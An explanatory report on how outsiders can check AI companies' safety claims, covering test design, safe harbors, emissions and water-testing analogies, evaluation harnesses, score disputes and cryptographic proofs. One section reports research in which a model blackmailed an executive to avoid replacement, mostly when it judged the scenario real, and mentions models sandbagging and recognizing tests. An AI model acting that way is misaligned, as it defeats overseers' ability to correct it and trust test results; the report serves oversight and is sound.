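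If all 200 answers to the heart attack descriptions are correct, it is safer to apply the rule of three to the 40 descriptions than to the 200 answers, because the five answers to each description aren't independent. This gives an upper limit of about 7.5% on the failure rate, rather than 1.5%, and even that assumes the descriptions resemble what real patients would write. Adding 40 new descriptions would improve the test much more than collecting five more answers to each existing one.

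If some answers are wrong, the volunteers should ask someone else to enter the same descriptions from a different account. If a failure appears in only two of 20 conversations, they should still report it, as two in 20. They should publish quickly, because the company may update the model, and then nobody else could repeat the test. They should publish everything except answers that could help someone commit a serious crime. They should describe those in general terms and send the details only to the company.

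### Account bans and safe harbors

Testers can lose their accounts for making harmful requests, though asking about heart attacks is unlikely to get them into trouble. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Many had promised the White House in 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems, yet leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent safety research. Boucher, an independent tester whose account had been suspended, feared that getting around the suspension might break US copyright law. He wrote that he was now "extremely reluctant" to do similar tests.

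*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies make two commitments to people who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. A legal safe harbor would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbor from losing their accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. But a criminal looking for dangerous information could also claim to be a researcher. Companies could reduce this risk by registering testers in advance, but then they would be choosing who checks their claims. An independent body could register testers instead.

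The law only partly protects people who test AI products. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting software flaws, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). Someone who shows that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for instance, hasn't found a security flaw in the usual sense. The new state laws on frontier AI create no offenses for researchers and offer them no safe harbor.

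In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced a voluntary framework that covers AI testing more broadly. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers and to support them if someone else does. Before testing, a journalist should look for such a promise and read the company's rules on publication. In its disclosure policy, for example, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find but asks them to notify the company first and coordinate the timing.

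Reporting a flaw to one company may not be enough, because other companies' models often have the same flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for flaw reports and a shared system for sending each report to every developer the flaw might affect. This would particularly help people without technical training, who are the least likely to know which other products have the same flaw or whom to contact.

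## Independent measurement of car emissions, drinking water and radiation

People who test a chatbot have to judge its answers, and a company can dispute their judgment. Pollution is easier to check because instruments can measure it. Outsiders took their own measurements and proved official assurances wrong about diesel cars in the United States and tap water in Flint, Michigan. In Japan, outsiders' measurements of radiation around Fukushima largely confirmed the official readings.

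### Volkswagen's diesel cars

From 2008, Volkswagen sold cars in the United States as "clean diesel". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had certified that they met its limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog and asthma attacks. The certification test takes place in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had expected the cars it helped expose to be clean. It commissioned tests of European diesel models sold in America to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could meet strict limits. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that their team at West Virginia University was awarded about $69,000 for the work. The team got its three cars from two rental agencies and a private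 owner, according to WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016), so the manufacturers had no chance to prepare them.

In spring 2013 the researchers put a portable exhaust analyzer in each car and drove five routes covering Californian cities, highways and hills. They also had the two Volkswagens tested in the state's certification laboratory. The table gives the nitrogen oxide results from *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014).

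| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About 50% of the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | About 36% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times the limit in the hills |

The team had ruled out several innocent explanations. They had checked the portable instrument against the laboratory's equipment on the Passat, and none of the cars had a fault code. The road tests started with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. Even so, Thompson and colleagues did not accuse Volkswagen of cheating and limited their conclusions to the three cars.

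The cars' software recognized the published test sequence and ran the emission controls fully only during the test, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. After the team presented its results in March 2014, federal and Californian regulators tested the cars themselves and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. The company blamed technical faults for about 18 months. It confessed in September 2015, after the regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The official notice that month covered about 482,000 cars that emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Its settlement required Volkswagen to start testing its cars on the road with the same type of portable instrument.

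Three cars were enough to uncover the problem because Volkswagen had installed the software in every diesel car it sold in the country, and the cars polluted heavily on most trips. The EPA's routine checks of cars already in use had found nothing.

### Lead in Flint's water

In April 2014 Flint stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began using the Flint River, without adding chemicals to stop the water from corroding pipes. Residents soon complained. A federal rule requires a city to take action if more than 10% of samples from high-risk homes contain over 15 micrograms of lead per liter. Flint reported that it met the rule. The City of Flint's *Frequently Asked Questions* added that blood tests showed no significant change, which suggested that the new water source had not increased people's exposure to lead.

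LeeAnne Walters, a Flint resident whose own water had extremely high lead levels, organized a citywide test with engineers from Virginia Tech. Volunteers left the water standing in their pipes for at least six hours, filled three bottles and sent them to the university's laboratory. Residents returned 277 of 300 kits, and 268 contained valid samples. *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis* (Pieper, Martin and colleagues, 2018) reports that 17% of these homes had more than 15 micrograms of lead per liter and a tenth had more than 26.8, the 90th percentile.

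The team had decided in advance that the problem would count as serious if more than 10% of homes were above 5 micrograms. In the first 252 samples the share was 40%, according to Flint Water Study's *Lead testing results for water sampled by residents* (2015), a page on the team's website. The 48 missing kits could not have changed the conclusion, because even if none of their samples had contained lead, 101 of 300 homes, or 34%, would have been above the threshold.

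Volunteers are not a random sample, and people who already suspected a problem with their water may have been more likely to take part. But the sample was also biased in the city's favor, because only 12% of the homes were known to have lead pipes connecting them to the water main, whereas the federal rule calls for at least half. When Pieper and colleagues recalculated the result for a sample with half lead pipes, the 90th percentile rose to about 31.7. The team suspected that the official tests had missed lead because residents had to run their taps for five minutes the night before.

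Brad Wurfel, a spokesman for Michigan's environment department, dismissed the researchers as specialists in finding lead. "They pull that rabbit out of that hat everywhere they go," he wrote to a local newspaper (quoted in Flint Water Study, 2015). But members of the team had coordinated a similar test in Detroit in 2010 and found that the water met federal standards, according to Flint Water Study's *Response to MDEQ's Press Release on Lead levels in Flint water*.

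A second, independent measurement made the findings much harder to dismiss. Mona Hanna-Attisha, a pediatrician at a Flint hospital, found that the share of young children with high blood lead levels had risen from 2.4% to 4.9% since the switch. The governor's office changed course in early October 2015, when state agencies finally acknowledged the extent of the problem, according to Michigan Public's *Flint task force report says Gov. Snyder relied on bad information* (2016). Flint went back to Detroit's water on October 16.

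Carmody (2016) reported that Virginia Tech spent more than $180,000 on the investigation, and the team estimated that its members also donated over 6,000 hours. The team continued testing many of the same homes. By August 2017 the 90th percentile lead level had fallen to 7.9, which no longer differed from the official figure, so residents who distrusted the state had independent evidence that the water had improved. The researchers also corrected the first impression their results had given, writing in Undark (2020) that lead levels had risen sharply in the first months of the crisis but had not been as bad overall as people first feared.

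### Radiation around Fukushima

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japanese officials published radiation readings, but at first these came from few places. Officials also held back computer forecasts of where the fallout would drift, and some people from the town of Namie fled into its path. Volunteers founded Safecast to make their own radiation map. They built a Geiger counter with a GPS receiver and sold it as a kit for a few hundred dollars. They attached it to their cars, and it recorded a reading every five seconds as they drove. The group has published well over 100 million readings, which anyone can download.

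The fallout had settled unevenly, so residents could learn little about their own street from a town's average. Safecast's map gave them much more detail but didn't show that official surveys had hidden radiation. Coletti, Hultquist and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of Safecast Data by Comparison to a U.S. Department of Energy Fukushima Prefecture Aerial Survey*, found that the volunteers' readings agreed closely with the US government's about which places had more radiation. The official readings were generally higher, perhaps partly because the volunteers drove mostly on paved roads, which rain washes fairly clean.

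Parents could trust every official radiation reading and still reject the official limit, because measurements can't determine how much radiation is acceptable. In April 2011 the Japanese government allowed schools to reopen where children might receive up to 20 millisieverts a year, twenty times the usual limit for the public, and one of its advisers resigned in protest.

### What made these measurements work

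In each case, outsiders measured a physical quantity in units both sides accepted and could compare it with an existing limit. They didn't need anyone's permission to rent a car, fill a bottle at home or drive down a road. The equipment was cheap compared with the harm at stake, although few Flint residents could have paid for the laboratory work themselves. Scientists calibrated instruments or compared the results with other data, which made the findings harder to dismiss. In the two American cases, an authority also had the power to act on the findings.

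Open data can mislead when there is nothing to compare them with. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of health problems after vaccination. Anyone can submit a report or download the data, and a report doesn't have to show that the vaccine caused the problem. Doctors had to report every death after COVID-19 vaccination, whatever its cause, and old and sick people were among the first to be vaccinated. In 2021 many people nevertheless cited the thousands of reported deaths as deaths caused by the vaccines.

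If 100 million people with a 1% chance of dying in any given year get an injection of salt water, about 19,000 of them will die within a week by coincidence. A few thousand reports of deaths after an injection are therefore no evidence of harm unless they exceed the number that would have occurred anyway. Specialists made that comparison in April 2021, when they found six cases of brain clots combined with low platelet counts after about 6.8 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. The combination is so rare that six cases were enough for US health agencies to recommend a pause. Counts of reported chatbot failures need the same care, because a popular product will attract more reports than an obscure one even if the popular one is safer.

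### AI models that recognize tests

Anyone can use a released chatbot without special permission, much as the West Virginia team rented its cars. But a model's danger has no unit of measurement, and for many AI risks the only specific limit is one the company chose. Outsiders also need to know that the model they test is the one the public uses, which cryptography may help to prove. Even then, the model may behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

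The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability by asking models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have told them apart correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Companies have since replaced the models in that study with much more capable ones.

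A model's ability to recognize a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave models access to email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in under 7% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested. Whatever led the model to its conclusion may also have affected whether it blackmailed him, so these figures don't prove that the conclusion caused the difference. They do show that good behavior in an obvious test is weak evidence about behavior elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra's ability to underperform undetected raises the same doubt about capability tests.

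Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat on emissions tests, and the company lied about it. But an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because its training data may include descriptions of AI tests and many test scenarios are visibly artificial. If a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, that is therefore not evidence of fraud by the developer.

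The AI problem may also be harder to detect. A drive through Los Angeles was enough to reveal the Volkswagens' excess emissions, but a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances could behave well in thousands of ordinary conversations. Carder and colleagues suggested that regulators use surprise driving tests or change the test sequence from time to time. Similarly, AI testers can base their tests on real tasks, which gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

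### What behavioral tests can verify

In May 2026 Seth and Sankarapu argued that behavioral tests, which examine only what a model does, cannot verify some of the safety claims that governments now ask companies to support. They consider these tests sufficient for showing that a model has a particular capability or for measuring how biased its answers are, but not for showing that it has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive people. Of the seven laws and policies they examined most closely, they rated Singapore's AI Verify program the best match between claims and evidence, because it mostly covers properties that tests can measure. These ratings depend partly on their judgment of what access outside testers should be able to get.

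Suppose a checker thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a harmful hidden objective, and suppose a model without one always passes the test. If a model with the objective would also always pass, the chance stays at 5% even after a thousand passes. But if it would fail half the time, one pass lowers the chance to 2.6%, and five independent passes lower it to about 0.2%.

The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that regulators don't need certainty. Good behavioral tests, combined in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough), can show that a risk is probably low, and regulators of aircraft and medical devices already act on probabilities. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do, while advanced AI has no comparable limits. The arithmetic makes the reply convincing for models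 that are bad at hiding things, provided the five tests in the example are independent, but a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize similar ones. Testers who see only a model's behavior may also be unable to tell how well it hides things.

Seth and Sankarapu also want companies to supply evidence from inside the model. One tool is a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier that can look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. In research they cite by Goldowsky-Dill and others, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If only one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe with that error rate would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case.

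Independent testers also usually lack the access to run probes, and a developer could train a model to satisfy a probe without making it more honest. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are immature and propose a voluntary trial. An outside body would repeat three kinds of internal test against pass marks fixed in advance, and publish the result even if the company failed. If the trial doesn't work, they want governments to ask companies for narrower claims. They say they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, testers routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

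People without technical expertise have to rely on a specialist to run a probe, but they can compare a company's wording with its tests themselves. Those tests alone may support the statement "We found no sign of a hidden objective in these tests", but the broader claim "The model has no hidden objective" needs evidence that the company may not have.

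## Re-running a company's safety tests

Outsiders can also repeat a company's test to see whether they get the same result. They use an evaluation harness, which is software that gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the results. Several harnesses are free, but outsiders can learn little about the company's figure from a re-run unless the company has disclosed how it ran the original test.

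### What an evaluation harness does

The table lists the choices someone has to make before running a refusal test.

| Part | What to specify | How it can affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model and which safeguards are on | A prerelease version may behave differently from the one on sale |
| Prompts | The requests and any instructions sent with them | Blunt requests are easier to recognize than disguised ones |
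| Settings | How long the model may reason and how random its answers are | Random answers mean that a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time |
| Tools | Whether the model can search the web or run programs | A model with tools can do harmful things as well as say them |
| Scorer | The person, program or model that judges each answer | A strict scorer counts a partial answer as a failure |
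| Sampling | The number of prompts, the tries per prompt and how to combine them | Counting the worst of ten tries gives a lower refusal rate than counting one |

*Inspect*, software developed by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Meridian Labs, automates most of the work of re-running a test. It sends each prompt to the model, gives the model tools in a sandbox if the test requires them, scores the answers and saves a log of every conversation. It comes with more than 200 ready-made tests. Users have to supply access to a model, usually through a paid account, and choose the settings. They should also check how Inspect scores the answers, because when it uses a model to grade them, the default grader is the model being tested.

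EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains another widely used harness. It lets users choose the tests, provides a standard setup for each one and calculates a margin of error automatically. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) show that a standard setup matters because scores can depend on how the prompt is formatted. On one set of science questions, the model Mixtral-8x7B scored 57% with one common format and 81% with another. An older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, did worse with the format that gave Mixtral its higher score.

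Two people who run the same test software can also agree on a wrong score if the software has a bug. The release notes for *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) list a fix for a bug that had corrupted some answers in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Because the code is public, outsiders could find and fix the bug.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests how a model behaves in longer conversations. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the three models it uses. An auditor model reads a short description of a scenario, then plays the user in a conversation of up to 30 turns with the target, the model being tested. The auditor can also go back and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the conversation on up to 38 kinds of behavior, citing the messages that support each score. Petri has more than 170 built-in scenarios,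 and running them all takes a few hours and costs a significant amount of money. Whoever runs Petri chooses and pays for all three models, and the company that provides the target may block an account that sends too many harmful requests.

Petri is better for finding problems than for checking a published percentage, because its auditor improvises. Meridian Labs recommends a companion tool, Bloom, for measuring one behavior reproducibly. Models can also detect that Petri's scenarios are artificial. To make tests more realistic, Anthropic has added an option to run them with a real product's instructions and surrounding software, but outsiders may not have those.

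### Repeating the 94% test

Suppose a company reports that its model refused 376 of 400 harmful prompts, or 94%, when given each prompt once. An outsider repeats the test and counts 364 refusals, or 91%. Does the outsider's result refute the company's claim?

The standard error measures how much a result varies by chance. For a refusal rate p and n prompts, it is √(p × (1 − p) / n), which is about 1.2 percentage points for the company's result. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about 2.3 points either way, so the company's figure is compatible with a true rate of roughly 91.7% to 96.3%.

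The outsider's 91% is just outside that range, but it has a margin of error too. Its standard error is about 1.4 points, so the standard error of the difference between the two results is √(1.2² + 1.4²), or about 1.9 points. The 3-point gap is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. If the true refusal rate were the same in both runs, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The re-run doesn't refute the claim, although a result of 90% or lower would have been hard to explain by chance. With 4,000 prompts in each run, a 3-point gap would be about five standard errors and very strong evidence of a real difference.

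The re-run didn't necessarily confirm the claim. Harmful answers rose from 24 to 36, a 50% increase, and 400 prompts are too few to show whether the increase is real.

This calculation treats the two runs as using separate samples of prompts. If both used the same 400, the outsider can learn more by comparing the answers prompt by prompt. Suppose the 24 prompts that failed the first time failed again, along with 12 new ones. If the changes were due to chance alone, some should go in each direction, and the probability that all 12 would go the same way is about 1 in 2,000. A company's claim is therefore much easier to check if it publishes the result for each prompt instead of only the total.

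### How a different scorer or prompt list changes the result

The margin of error covers only chance, not the scorer's mistakes, which can shift the result by several points however many prompts the test contains. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the share of answers that the scorer will label harmful. If the true share of harmful answers is a, and the scorer catches a share t of them but wrongly flags a share f of the safe answers, the measured share averages t × a + f × (1 − a).

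In the example, suppose the model actually gives harmful answers to 6% of the prompts. An outsider's scorer catches 90% of those answers but also wrongly flags 4% of the refusals as harmful, perhaps because they repeat words from the request. The measured share of harmful answers is then 0.9 × 6% plus 0.04 × 94%, or about 9.2%. The scorer's errors alone have lowered the measured refusal rate from 94% to about 91%.

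A scorer may suit one model's style better than another's, so using the same scorer for every model doesn't solve the problem. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the scorer correctly judges 80% of the answers from each. Yet it reports a harmful-answer rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes about them. They also cite a real case in which two scorers often mistook a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. Outsiders can detect such errors by having people grade a random sample of each model's answers.

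The number of tries can matter even more. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison that reported success rates of 31% and 89% for two methods of attacking a model's safeguards. The first method got one answer per harmful request, while the second got 392 and kept the one that looked most harmful.

They then attacked a model without any special method. Another study had found that Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of 160 harmful requests when asked once. Chouldechova and colleagues made each request 50 times, with a setting that made the answers very random, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. The best attack in the other study had reached 88%. The two studies used different scorers, so these figures aren't exactly comparable, but repetition could account for most of such an attack's apparent power.

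Some of those 160 requests were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten requests about politics. If 40 of the 400 prompts in the refusal test were harmless, a model that answered those and refused 94% of the rest would score only about 85%. A layperson with access to the prompts can spot this kind of error as easily as a specialist.

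Still, re-runs often come fairly close to the published scores. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper about a new family of language models, compares 18 published scores for other models with re-runs that used different testing software. The median difference was about two points. Two scores on programming tests differed by roughly 13 points because the original tests had generated or processed the answers differently. These were tests of ability on models that anyone can download, so re-runs of safety tests on a company's private system may well differ more.

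### Cases where the scores disagreed

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test. The research group Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. OpenAI's figure was for a prerelease version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have given the model better tools or more computing time, and may have used an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the 290 in Epoch's test.

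Epoch's re-run showed that customers shouldn't expect the performance OpenAI reported, though it didn't show that OpenAI had invented its number. The smaller o3-mini had a similar gap, and Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that he was "pretty sure there is no publicly accessible way" to reach that model's higher score. The foundation that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests also found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the preview it had tested in December, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

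The dispute over Meta's Llama 4 had a clearer outcome. On the website LMArena, people vote on which of two chatbots' answers they prefer. In April 2025 an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). It then tested the version Meta had released to the public, which ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. LMArena also tightened its rules.

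Meta denied artificially boosting Llama 4's scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, Forlini reported. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the release. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score will overstate its results even if it does everything else properly. Among 27 equally good models, the top score will be about two standard errors too high on average. In a refusal test with 400 prompts, that would add about two points.

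Some disputes are about numbers that only the company can produce. During the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI changed the score of its older model GPT-5.6 Sol on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. Forlini found the change by comparing saved copies of the announcement, which anyone could have done. OpenAI later told Forlini that it was considering restoring the lower figure, because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Customers therefore couldn't have reproduced the 11.5% by running the test themselves.

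A re-run can also agree with the original because both used the same bad questions. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed 12 more, 42% of the test in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Outsiders had little chance of finding these errors because Epoch had published only 12 of the problems.

### Tests that are hard to publish

Epoch had good reason to keep the other problems private, because developers train models on text from the internet and a model may learn the answers to a published test. As a compromise, Epoch publishes its instructions to the model and the model's complete attempts at the public problems. However, OpenAI paid for the test and owns 300 of the original problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI can see those problems and their solutions, except for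 a holdout set. OpenAI can therefore see problems hidden from the public in a test on which it reports its own score.

Epoch AI also tests models on unsolved math problems, which have no answers to leak. It had counted 17 solved by late October 2026, and it publishes some of the solutions as proofs that a computer can check. A refusal test can't work this way, but whoever runs it could publish old prompts after replacing them.

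Other tests, such as questions about making biological weapons, are dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the NeurIPS conference sort safety claims into three tiers of access and limit what a paper may conclude in each.

| Tier | When it applies | What the researchers must provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no serious risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for a re-run | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
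| Controlled | Publication is risky but confidential review is possible | The test materials for approved reviewers, and a public summary with reasons for anything left out | A strong conclusion with stated limits |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | A public explanation of why | Background only, not a claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

Each claim would also need a scope statement listing the model version tested, the test conditions, the safeguards running and the uncertainty in the results. One objection is that a repeatable test may still reveal little about a model in real use. The scope statement can't remove that uncertainty, but it would make readers aware of it.

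Another objection is that the few people qualified to review such material often have ties to the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would accept only unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes, and would exclude anyone who had worked with the researchers in the past five years. These rules would make reviewers less likely to serve the companies' interests, but would also shrink an already small pool. The confidential panel would at first review at most five papers per conference.

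The biggest weakness is that companies don't need a conference to publish a safety claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review and submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS. That may be true of research papers, but companies publish system cards themselves on launch day. Legislators could apply the same rule to system cards, so that a company couldn't justify a release with evidence it had shown to nobody.

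*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for what companies should disclose about their tests of chemical and biological dangers. It has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of good reporting. Companies can use it as a checklist before publishing a report, and outsiders can use it to grade the published report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three company reports from spring 2025 with the standard.

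The first version of STREAM covers only those two kinds of danger, and companies don't have to follow it. A company could also meet every criterion while describing a badly designed test. Even a full description doesn't give outsiders the dangerous questions they would need to re-run the test. A checklist can still help laypeople, who can notice that a report leaves out the number of questions even if they can't judge the questions themselves.

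### Asking an AI agent to run the test

Until recently, a layperson with all the materials would still have needed a programmer. Now an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, can do much of the programming. The UK AI Security Institute publishes a version of Inspect's manual written for AI models, and a plugin helps coding agents monitor a test and read its logs.

There is good evidence that AI agents can repeat published work when they have the original materials. In CORE-Bench, a test from Princeton University, agents get the code and data behind scientific papers and must reproduce the results. In 2024 the best agent succeeded on 21% of the hardest tasks. In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the Princeton team's own agent software and 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code. After correcting grading errors by hand, the team put the score at 95% and declared the test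 solved. All three of these scores came from the same model, so the rise from 42% to 95% was due entirely to better agent software and corrected grading.

Companies rarely provide that much material for their safety tests. An agent that lacks a detail, such as the exact definition of a refusal, may make a plausible choice and carry on. The user should ask it to list every choice it made and mark the ones that the company's documents don't support. If many are unsupported, the agent has run a new test rather than re-run the company's.

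AI can also help check the test questions. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right but had people review them before it published corrected scores.

The agent may come from the company whose claim it is checking. This is a small risk when the agent installs software and sends prompts, because a person can check the log to see what it sent and what came back. The risk is greater when the agent scores the answers. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research showing that models tend to favor their own output, and a lenient grader could miss the failures that the re-run is meant to find. A grader from a competitor avoids that problem but may have other biases. It is better to use graders from two companies and have a person read every answer on which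 they disagree.

A person could read all 400 answers in a little over three hours, at 30 seconds each. This would let them check the scoring directly, but it wouldn't work for a test in which only a biologist could tell whether an answer was dangerous.

The outsider still can't see which model produced the answers. The log records which version the outsider requested, but the model runs on the company's computers, and only the company knows whether it used that version with the usual safeguards. Attestation by secure hardware could eventually provide evidence of which version and safeguards the company used.

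## Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

Cryptography and secure hardware can provide evidence of which model produced the answers in a safety test, without the company having to hand over the model. Both used to work only for small models, but in 2026 researchers applied cryptographic proofs to a model with 400 billion parameters. This evidence can be very strong, but most safety claims go beyond what it can support.

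### Committing to a test before release

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. This lets a company make a hash commitment, in which it publishes a file's hash, keeps the file secret, and can later show that it hasn't changed the file.

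A company could use one to support the claim that its model refuses 94% of harmful requests:

1. Before it finishes training the model, the company puts the 400 prompts, the scoring rules and the pass mark in one file, along with a long random number.
2. It publishes the file's 64-character hash somewhere it can't edit later, such as a newspaper.
3. When the model is ready, the company runs the test and announces that the model refused 376 of the 400 prompts.
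4. It publishes the file, or shows it to a confidential reviewer if the prompts are dangerous. Anyone who has the file can compute its hash with free software and compare it with the one in the newspaper.

If the company had dropped 20 prompts that the model kept failing, or lowered the pass mark, the hashes wouldn't match. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents. Without it, if a company committed only to a whole-number pass mark from 0 to 100, a rival could hash all 101 possible files and see which one matched.

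A person without technical expertise can make this comparison directly, and it would give AI tests some of the protection that a registry gives clinical trials. But the company could commit to ten different tests and reveal only the one with the best score. Outsiders need a complete list of the company's commitments so they can ask about any it never reveals. A commitment also doesn't stop a company from training its model on prompts it wrote itself.

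The company can also hash its model, which identifies the exact version. But outsiders can't check that hash without the model file, so they need another kind of evidence.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna wants to convince Ben, who is color-blind, that one of two balls is red and the other green, without telling him which is which. Ben puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

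For an AI model, the statement to be proved is that the model with a certain hash gave a certain answer to a certain prompt. Producing an answer takes billions of additions and multiplications. In the newest systems, the company's computer records these steps and encodes the record so that a single false step would cause errors throughout it. The computer commits to the encoded record with hashes and then reveals a few parts of it. The company can't choose which parts, because a formula picks them using the hashes. A checking program confirms that the parts are consistent, and added randomness can keep them from revealing the model.

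*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to test scores. The system makes a proof for each answer and bundles the proofs, so anyone can confirm that a single model gave all the answers. The company can also keep the answers private and prove only the score, but then someone has to check the program that calculates it. A customer who later doubts an answer can challenge the company to prove that it came from the same model.

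The largest model tested had only about a million parameters. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, proving one token (a word or part of a word) took 46 minutes. At that speed, proving 400 answers of 100 tokens each would take about three and a half years on one machine.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that its responses came from that model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. One chip produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second, while the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

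*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another system that proved a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. At that rate, a company could prove all 400 answers in the refusal test in about ten hours for $26, if each prompt and its answer together came to 4,096 tokens.

Ordinary AI chips round numbers in ways that can vary from run to run, so both systems produce proofs about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of its main test model picked the same next token as the original at 86% of positions in a standard text. Unless the company served the whole-number version to its customers, the proof would be about a slightly different model from the one they use.

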